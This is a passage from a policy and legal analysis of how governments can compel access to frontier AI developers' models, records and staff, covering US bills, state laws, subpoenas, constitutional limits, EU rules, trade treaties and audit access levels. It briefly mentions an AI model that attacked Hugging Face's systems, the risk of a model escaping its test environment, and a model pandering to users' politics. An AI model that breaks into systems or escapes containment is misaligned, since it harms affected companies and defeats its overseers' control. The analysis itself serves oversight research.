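The most detailed bill before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give private inspectors a right of access and let the government see much of what they find. Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring it, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI, a leading developer, supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

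The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets two levels of outside scrutiny. A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The auditor could see records and systems and speak to staff, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking.

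A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need an independent verification organisation. Unlike the auditor, the verifier would judge whether the safety framework is good enough. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would cover internal use of models as well as public releases. Any security rules the developer set for the verifier would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access.

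The developer chooses and hires its verifier, which could make the verifier reluctant to offend it. The bill's main protection against this is that verifiers need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce, who must revoke it if models the verifier has approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier keeps its licence if it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would be immune from them except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

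Government officials would mostly work from the verifiers' findings. On request, the under secretary and the attorney general could see the verifier's full report and its supporting materials, which might well include logs and test transcripts. For the simpler annual audit, they could request only a redacted report. Another clause requires developers to send the under secretary unredacted copies of anything they publish with redactions. This seems to cover the audit report, but the clause does not mention the attorney general. The under secretary could also order a new assessment at any time, for example after an incident, but the bill does not let officials enter a laboratory or test a model themselves.

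A developer that refused a verifier access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year of refusal, and a court could order it to comply. By Christoph's estimate, the EU's cap for a single refusal by Alphabet would be more than twenty times that yearly total.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The department would have no inspectors of its own, so it would probably depend on verifiers and incident reports for that evidence. Verifiers would have to alert the department within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed such a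 risk.

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. It might have prevented the June restrictions in the form they took. A future administration could still argue that an export control rested on some other ground, such as keeping a technology from a rival country.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The text specifically mentions requirements to provide weights, training data or source code for an audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as targets. If the bill passed as written, states could not demand this kind of access, and federal officials would still have no direct access.

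### Two bills that go further

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would give the government direct access. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to provide materials necessary for the programme, which could include:

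- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- the model weights;
- the software that runs it, and details of its training and design.

The penalty for refusing would be a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A developer that had not complied also could not deploy its system, and releasing a model's weights to the public would count as deployment. The duty to provide materials does not depend on deployment, so it seems to cover models that a company uses only internally.

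A developer could meet all these duties and still release a dangerous model, because the ban on deployment applies only if the developer fails to take part or supply the materials. A bad test result would not trigger it. The department would report the risks to the developer and recommend rules to Congress. Its recommendations would include options for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, which could one day help enforce a cap on computation.

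The bill has no rules for storing the weights or protecting trade secrets. If the department asked for copies, it would hold every frontier developer's most valuable files, and its security would matter as much as theirs. The bill also covers only "materials and information", so it would not let officials search a company's offices or question its engineers.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes that body as a cabinet-level agency.

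Such a ban would need far more inspection than the other two bills. It would apply to development, so inspectors would have to find forbidden work inside a company before any product existed. The definition also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. To test for that, inspectors might have to modify the model themselves, which would require access to its internals.

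### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set up a body of inspectors or require companies to give the state their model weights or logs.

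New York's RAISE Act follows the same model but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by California, New York and Illinois.

Only Illinois mandates audits. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Auditors will get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may set security and confidentiality conditions. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

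Illinois's audits will be narrow. Auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements, but the developer writes the framework. If the framework doesn't limit automated AI research, for example, the auditor has no such limit to check. Congress could also override the law before the first audit in 2028. In December 2025, Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

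### Subpoenas and court discovery

State and federal authorities can also obtain information from a company through general legal powers. California's attorney general can subpoena records and testimony during an investigation, before filing suit, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue similar demands when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. Once a case is in court, each side can obtain evidence from the other through discovery. Under both federal and California rules, a party may inspect, copy and test electronic records and question witnesses under oath.

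California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case survives any early attempt to dismiss it, the state can use discovery to request the test environment's logs, internal warnings and staff messages. It can also make engineers testify, which the European Commission cannot do in its own inquiry into the same incident.

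Discovery in copyright cases can give litigants extensive access to AI developers' data. In the New York Times' suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on secured computers that the company provided, and in late 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Many proposals for AI inspection recommend an arrangement like the one for the training data, in which the inspecting side can examine material while the owner keeps control of the copies.

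Discovery is nevertheless a slow way to enforce a boundary. The state must already have grounds for a legal claim, and it can ask only for evidence relevant to that claim. OpenAI can object to each request, a judge can restrict who sees the answers, and a settlement could end the process before much becomes public. Discovery therefore works best for investigating a known incident. A regulator that wanted to check every developer each quarter would need a standing power to inspect them, and American courts limit warrantless inspections.

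### Britain's institute and its other regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. The government set it up in 2023 within its technology department and gave it no statutory power to make developers provide a model. It has run some of its pre-release tests jointly with CAISI. The government's 2025 memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding, so either company could withdraw without breaking a contract.

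Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, already has the inspection powers that the institute lacks. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can require an organisation to open its premises, show its equipment and documents, and make staff available for interview. The Commissioner can fine an organisation that fails to comply up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI developer that trains on personal data in Britain could face such an inspection, but only to check compliance with data protection law, not to find out whether its model can help build a weapon.

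### China's duty to cooperate

Article 19 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires providers to cooperate when authorities inspect them. They must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work. They must also provide technical and data support. The article does not mention weights or source code, but "support" is broad enough that a company would probably find it hard to refuse either. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

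Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, they can suspend its service.

The Chinese rules are only a partial precedent for enforcing limits on dangerous capabilities. Much of their content covers what a service tells the public, including politically forbidden material. Like the EU's AI Act, they also exclude research that has not reached the public. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to people in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model for internal use without having any duties to inspectors under these measures, although Chinese authorities have other laws they could use.

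### Who can compel what

| Who | What they can compel | Legal basis | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nothing; developers choose to provide models | Agreements | No stated penalty |
| NSA and partner agencies | Nothing; developers may offer up to 30 days' early access | Executive Order 14409 | No stated penalty, but possible pressure |
| US Commerce Department | Limits on foreign access, and related records | Export-control law | Civil or criminal penalties |
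| California now, New York from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Civil penalties |
| Private auditors in Illinois, from January 2028 | Materials reasonably needed for the audit | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Civil penalties |
| US investigators and parties to lawsuits | Relevant records and sworn testimony; in lawsuits, testing of electronic records | Subpoenas and discovery | Court orders and sanctions |
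| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers choose to provide models | Voluntary agreements | No penalty |
| UK Information Commissioner | Entry, documents and interviews about personal data | Data Protection Act 2018 | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Chinese authorities | Explanations of data and algorithms, with technical support | Interim Measures, Article 19 | Correction order, then possible suspension |
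| Licensed verifiers, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Unredacted records, systems and access to staff | Federal bill | Up to $1 million a day |
| US Energy Department, if the Hawley-Blumenthal bill passes | Code, training data and weights | Federal bill | At least $1 million a day, and no deployment |

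## What courts and treaties allow

A legislature could write a broader right of inspection than any of these, but courts would have to uphold it. An American developer could argue that an inspection is an unreasonable search, that giving up a trade secret is a loss of property, or that a required report is compelled speech. EU courts protect business premises, and several trade treaties restrict demands for source code. Judges developed most of the relevant rules in disputes over motels, scrapyards, pesticides and drug prices, so applying them to an AI laboratory involves some guesswork.

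### May US inspectors enter without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it covers businesses as well as homes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to admit a housing inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the city could not punish him for it. The Court also made such warrants easier to get by letting inspectors rely on general standards, such as the time since the last inspection, without suspecting a violation in a particular building.

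*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the same approach to workplace safety inspections. The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal inspector, and the Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it picked the business under a neutral plan. A regulator that inspected every frontier developer each quarter could presumably meet that standard without evidence of wrongdoing.

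There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In the US Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen car parts. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
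3. The statute makes inspections regular and predictable enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

Inspectors may look for regulatory breaches under such a scheme even if they are likely to find evidence of crimes, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. A city ordinance let police demand a motel's guest register on the spot, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Little interprets the decision as restricting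 the earlier doctrine (*An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*).

Frontier AI has a plausible claim to be the fifth closely regulated industry. The Court excluded hotels partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public, which is harder to say of a company whose models have broken into another company's systems. The claim's weakness is the lack of regulation. The Court looks for a comprehensive scheme that makes owners aware they will be inspected periodically, and it gave no weight to rules that apply to businesses in general. The United States has no federal licence for AI developers, and California's disclosure law is less than a year old.

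An industry can count as closely regulated even if its regulation is recent. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court warned that if the length of regulation were the only test, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. Congress could therefore strengthen the case for treating AI as closely regulated by passing detailed rules on security, testing and record-keeping. An inspection clause alone probably wouldn't be enough, since the Court remarked in *Patel* that Los Angeles had "wisely" not argued that its ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

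Even then, *Burger*'s second condition would be difficult to meet. The government would argue that a developer with advance notice could delete its logs in seconds. Los Angeles made much the same argument about guest registers, and the Court answered that police can get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the register until a hearing. A log that hundreds of employees can edit remotely is harder to guard, but a surprise warrant would work as well for a data centre as for a motel. Meeting the third condition depends mostly on how the law is drafted. The mining law required inspections at least four times a year, and an AI law could set a similar schedule.

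Congress could also try to make consent to inspections a condition of a licence, but that is risky too. A federal appeals court has revived a claim that a state law unconstitutionally made business owners give up their Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Requiring a warrant when a developer refuses entry seems much safer, and the regulator usually wouldn't need one because most businesses consent.

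### When a subpoena is enough

An agency can get a company's records more easily than it can enter its premises. It can issue an administrative subpoena itself, without probable cause to suspect a breach, provided the company can object before it suffers a penalty. The US Supreme Court noted in *Patel* that federal agencies had about 335 powers to issue such subpoenas in 2002. Judges generally enforce a subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject and the demand is relevant and reasonably specific.

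Both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would punish refusal with daily fines. If the fines accumulated before a judge heard a developer's objections, the developer could argue that it was in the same position as the motel owners. Congress could avoid most of this problem by starting the fines after the judge rules.

A subpoena is well suited to enforcing a cap on computation. The regulator could subpoena a cloud company's bills and chip logs, and the developer would have little ground to object. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's own records of his account. The Court has since made an exception for phone-location data, but records of a company's use of rented chips are much closer to bank records. The Stored Communications Act gives more protection to the files that customers keep in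 the cloud, which could include model weights.

A subpoena mainly produces things that already exist, and the company usually does the searching. It is poorly suited to inspectors who want to train a model further, watch how staff handle an alarm or test whether an attacker could reach the weights. Those inspectors need a warrant or a statute that orders the developer to provide working access. Access to source code can also be politically sensitive even when the legal power exists, as the US derivatives regulator found when it proposed to read trading firms' code without a subpoena.

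In staff interviews, engineers could invoke their constitutional privilege against self-incrimination and decline to answer questions that might expose them to prosecution. The company itself has no such privilege, so it must produce even damaging records.

### Is forced disclosure of a trade secret a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a trade secret can be property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned data that the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its products registered. Monsanto objected to the agency publishing the data and using it to judge rivals' applications. The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law said when Monsanto handed the data over:

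| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No, because Monsanto had no promise to rely on |
| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA must not publish data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 1978 | The EPA may publish health, safety and environmental data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and wanted the registration |

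An AI law should state from the start what inspectors may do with what they learn. If inspectors saw an effective defence against model theft at one laboratory and then required it at another, this would resemble Monsanto's complaint that its data was used to benefit rivals. If the law had promised the first laboratory strict secrecy, the government might owe it compensation.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best precedent for developers. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish the lists. A federal appeals court held that the law was a taking. According to the lead opinion, publication would destroy the value of the recipes, and permission to keep selling a lawful product was not the kind of benefit Monsanto had received in exchange for its data. The judges in the majority disagreed on the reasoning, which weakens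 the precedent.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) reached the opposite result, and it matters more for AI because the Ninth Circuit is California's federal appeals court. Oregon makes drug companies report and explain large price increases, and the state may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. Companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by the end of 2023, and Oregon hadn't published any of the information. The court compared the right to sell drugs in Oregon to Monsanto's pesticide registration. It distinguished a 2015 case, *Horne*, in which raisin growers had to hand over 47% of their crop to sell the rest.

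The decision also had limits. The drug makers had challenged every possible use of the publication power at once, so a company could still sue over a particular disclosure. The court relied partly on the long history of drug regulation, and an AI developer could argue that it had much less reason to expect disclosure when it invested in its models.

All three disputes involved handing secrets to the public or to competitors. A company keeps nearly all of its advantage if an inspector reads its training method but doesn't disclose it, so a takings claim against confidential inspection looks weak, especially if the inspector works on the company's premises and takes no copies. Even a good claim might not stop an inspection, because the Court held in *Monsanto* that a company can't block a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards.

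The law gives developers less protection when someone steals their secrets from the government. If hackers stole model weights from an agency's servers, a court might well find no taking under the Fifth Amendment, because the government hadn't chosen to release them. The developer could try to sue for negligence, but federal law shields the government from liability for many decisions that involve policy judgement. A developer worried mainly about leaks would therefore benefit more from strict security rules than from a takings claim.

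### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test with an AI developer also concerns publication. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. According to Goodwin (2026), the company's central claim is that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

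On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he agreed datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which also weakened xAI's case.

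xAI argues in part for a "per se" taking, which would entitle it to compensation without the usual weighing of economic harm and expectations. A commentator for LawAI, a legal research organisation, knows of no one who has won that argument over a trade secret. Timing may be xAI's stronger point. The law covers models released since 2022, before California passed it, and *Monsanto* makes a good deal depend on what a company could have expected at the time.

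The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would leave the main constitutional questions for later.

A developer that objects to an inspection must prove that it has a trade secret by describing the secret specifically enough for a judge to tell it from common knowledge in the field. Courts can take such evidence under seal, but the developer would still be showing its methods to another part of the state to keep them from an inspector.

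### Is a required report compelled speech?

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. If a court treats a required report as fully protected speech, it applies strict scrutiny, and the government must show that the rule closely fits a compelling interest. If the report is "commercial speech", roughly information that helps people in a transaction, the government only has to show that the rule reasonably fits a substantial interest.

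The Oregon drug case suggests that a duty to report to an agency is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a duty to notify the public. The Ninth Circuit cited earlier decisions upholding requirements to report cash payments to the tax authority and investors' holdings to the securities regulator, and it found "compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to such duties. It upheld Oregon's law, however, because it considered the reports commercial speech. Judge Bea dissented on this point and would have applied strict scrutiny to the duty to explain pricing strategy.

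In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court applied strict scrutiny to a California requirement that online businesses report on risks to children, even though the reports would have been confidential. The requirement made businesses give opinions on a contested subject. On this reasoning, a duty to assess in writing whether a model might cause a catastrophe is more open to a speech challenge than a duty to hand over a compute log. An inspector who reads an existing log doesn't make the company say anything new, so direct inspection may be easier to defend on speech grounds than reporting laws, which legislators usually regard as the milder option.

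Limits on internal use could be harder to enforce through reports. The Ninth Circuit called the Oregon reports commercial speech partly because they described drugs that people could buy. In xAI's case, Judge Bernal reasoned that training-data summaries help people choose between AI products. A research model that never leaves the company has no buyers, so its developer could argue that a report about it deserves full protection. The state could answer that strict scrutiny shouldn't apply to reports made to an agency, but the Ninth Circuit has not clearly adopted that rule.

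xAI has a better chance here than on its takings claim. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win on speech, though not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law, arguing that large companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems.

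The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision on both speech and trade secrets, and SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the petition as pending. Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that the justices asked for the federal government's views on 22 June. xAI (2026) filed a brief arguing that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limiting principle. A broad ruling for the drug makers would threaten state disclosure laws first, but it could also affect the reports and risk assessments that inspectors would use to decide where to look.

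### What protects secrets in government hands

Two US statutes provide most of the protection for a developer's material once a federal agency holds it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without that promise.

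The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act only partly protect companies' confidential data. The Trade Secrets Act allows any disclosure that another law authorises, and the Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that the act is "not a guarantee of confidentiality". In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Court held that companies can't sue under the act directly, although they can ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release their data. It also held that Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold records but doesn't require it to. Congress can also ask for the records, because the exemptions don't apply to it.

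The largest gap in legal protection for AI trade secrets may be outside experts. The Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees, so a contractor who tests a model for an agency and leaks its secrets might face only a lawsuit for breach of contract. Several proposals for AI inspection rely on such experts because governments employ few of their own. Congress could close the gap by extending the Act's criminal penalty to them. It could also forbid the release of weights and source code instead of leaving the choice to the agency.

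### What limits inspectors in the European Union?

Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, once held that a "home" did not include business premises. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate convention that binds every EU country, later took the opposite view.

The Court of Justice took account of that change in *Roquette Frères* (2002), a case about a competition inspection at a French starch company. The Court spelled out the limited role of a national judge who authorises officials to use force, and Article 75a of the AI Act now repeats that role for AI systems. The Commission must have reasonable grounds for its suspicion. The judge can ask the Commission to explain that suspicion but can't demand the evidence.

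In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the German railway company argued that the Commission needed a judge's approval before inspecting it. The Court disagreed, because EU judges could fully review the inspection afterwards. In *Patel*, by contrast, the chance of review had to come before the penalty.

The railway still won part of its case. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint against another part of the business, and they found documents about it. The Court annulled two later inspection decisions that resulted. Officials may act on something they find by chance, but they can't use one investigation to search for evidence for another. The AI Office would face the same objection if it used an inspection over ChatGPT as a pretext for investigating the underlying model. Article 75a's permission to reuse findings wouldn't overcome that objection,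 because the Charter ranks above the Act. It would be safer to name both suspicions in the inspection decision.

These competition cases start from a suspicion, so they don't directly support routine visits. EU law does allow routine inspection in other areas. For example, the European Central Bank can inspect banks as part of ordinary supervision. A similar power over AI developers would probably be lawful if the legislation defined its purpose and gave companies access to a court.

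In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a tax office's demand for a copy of an entire server that several companies shared. The court found that the demand interfered with the companies' rights but was justified, partly because the tax office had to seal the copy and destroy it after the review. An AI regulator could adopt the same safeguards when copying logs and internal messages.

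EU officials also have a duty of secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and it continues after they leave office. The AI Act's Article 78 adds that authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattack and must delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission's July regulation extends these duties to the outside experts the Commission appoints, which gives developers clearer protection than American law does. The words "strictly necessary" might help a developer that doesn't want to hand over a copy of its weights. If evaluators can do the same tests on the developer's servers, the Commission would struggle to explain why it needs a copy.

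### Do trade treaties protect source code?

Companies have long feared that foreign governments would demand their code and pass it to local rivals, so trade negotiators wrote clauses that restrict such demands. Three agreements show how much the wording varies: the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada; the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain; and the EU-UK trade agreement.

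| Clause | What a government may not do | Main exception for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Require access to source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Access "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Require access to the source code of mass-market software on the same kinds of condition | None for inspections, but a government may require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
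| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | Require access to source code at all | Regulators' demands under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online"; also courts and competition authorities |

The clauses protect only software that belongs to a person or company from another member of the same agreement, so the United States can demand code from OpenAI without breaching any of them. The EU has no such agreement with the United States, so American developers can't invoke one when the AI Office asks for their code under Article 92. A British developer could invoke Article 207 against such a request, and a Canadian developer could invoke the USMCA against a US inspection law.

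Whether the USMCA would allow a standing right of inspection depends on the meaning of "specific" in its exception. A scheduled visit to a named developer, with a defined subject and an end date, looks like a specific inspection even if the regulator repeats it every quarter. Permanent access to a company's code repository, or a rule that every developer must deposit its code with the government, is harder to describe that way. The exception also requires safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

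The penalty for refusal also matters, because the USMCA bars a demand for code only when it is a condition of selling or using software. A law that punished refusal only with fines might fall outside the clause. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment is much more clearly a condition of sale, so the US government would need to rely on the exception if the developer were Canadian.

The CPTPP has the weakest exception but also the narrowest ban. The ban covers only mass-market software, which would hardly include an unreleased research model, and it excludes software used for critical infrastructure. For a popular chatbot, a regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary for purposes such as public order and the protection of life.

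The EU-UK exception could plausibly cover an inspection of the filters that stop a chatbot from helping users build weapons. It is a poor match for the risk that a model escapes from a test environment, because that risk has little to do with users online. The agreement's general and security exceptions might cover it, but a regulator would have to argue that they apply.

Model weights probably don't count as source code under any of the three treaties. Source code ordinarily means instructions that people write and read, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. The Commission's own regulation lists access to source code and access to weights separately. A developer's best counterargument is that the clauses exist to prevent forced technology transfers, and that weights are now its most valuable technology. The USMCA offers a second argument because it also protects algorithms, which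 it defines as sequences of steps. But it protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and weights are stored in a separate file. If this narrower reading is right, the treaties protect the programs around a model but don't prevent inspection of the model itself.

Companies generally can't enforce these clauses themselves. They have to persuade their own government to bring a dispute, which may end in tariffs years later. The treaties are therefore more of a diplomatic risk for a regulator than a way for a developer to stop an inspection.

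### Can an inspector reach across a border?

International law generally forbids one state to enforce its laws on another's territory, so a European official has no authority to enter a data centre in Virginia without American consent. But the EU can order a company that sells models in Europe to provide access from wherever it keeps them, and fine it if it refuses. Some commercial models also run in European data centres, where officials could examine at least the deployed version. Models that a developer uses only for its own research are much less likely to be there.

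US export controls can turn this into a direct conflict of laws. Under US rules, an "export" includes showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States, and the definition of a release expressly covers visual or other inspection. If the United States controlled a model's technology for export to Europe, a French inspector looking at it in San Francisco would need a US licence, and so would a colleague who logged in from Brussels. The controls generally do not cover material that a developer has published, such as the weights of an open model.

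The June order to keep foreign nationals away from two Anthropic models shows that this could happen. Kerry mentions no exception for allied regulators. If the AI Office had been able to demand access to either model that month, Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking American law and risking an EU fine. It could have argued that it was not at fault, but courts don't always excuse a company because another country's law forbids compliance. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American judges from ordering its disclosure.

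To prevent such conflicts, a government could license inspectors from allied countries in advance. US export rules already contain an exception for some shipments to cooperating governments, and the Commerce Department could write a similar one for model evaluations. Kerry recommends joint safety reviews with trusted partners, including of the most advanced models, through the international network of AI safety institutes. But foreign diplomats complained to Kerry that Project Glasswing, the review of Mythos before its release, was at first open only to American participants.

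The White House's unpublished framework could add another barrier. Conner lists as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that joined the American review might be unable to give the same model to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to require access. The AI Office could fine a developer that refused access, but it would then be punishing the company for keeping an agreement with the US government.

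## What can be proved from each level of access

Even a regulator with full legal powers has to decide what access to request, since each level lets it prove some things and not others. Auditors disagree about how much they can prove with queries alone. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries are too weak for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, soon disagreed in a post on her blog, mathbabe, titled *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

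### Are queries enough?

| Objection by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can't try every input, so they guess which ones matter and may miss strange failures. | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. |
| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where. |
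| Results can mislead, because a system may pass a discrimination test even though its reasoning is flawed. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. |
| Outside methods of explaining a model's answers are unreliable, and so are the model's own explanations. | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm. |
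| Queries reveal little about how to fix a failure. | An auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest. |

O'Neil accepts that queries can't separate a system's parts, reliably explain its answers or show how to repair it, but she doesn't think an auditor needs any of that. For enforcement she is largely right, because a regulator can prove that a chatbot gave a forbidden answer without knowing why.

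Her reply about untested inputs is weaker. Historical data comes from the company's files, so her audits rely on a form of records access as well as on outputs. They also need many past decisions to examine. A lender makes thousands, so an auditor can look for unfair treatment in the totals. But a newly trained model has no users yet, and a regulator can't wait for someone to build a weapon with it before assessing it.

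O'Neil's view therefore suits rules that require safeguards in deployed products, where failures happen often enough to be counted, while Casper and colleagues' view suits capability thresholds, which a regulator has to check before any harm occurs.

Casper and colleagues also explain that an auditor who can see inside a model can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also disturb the model's internal activity directly. This is a stronger attack than any typed prompt, so withstanding it is better evidence that the model is safe. Internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if nothing in a model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably doesn't pander to users' politics. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading internals are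 immature and that some attacks using only queries work well.

More recent work mostly supports matching the type of access to the task. Charnock and colleagues add that the results of query-only tests depend on how skilfully the evaluator draws out a model's abilities. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) finds that extra queries matter most for measuring unfairness, and internal access for detecting manipulated answers.

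### How many queries it takes

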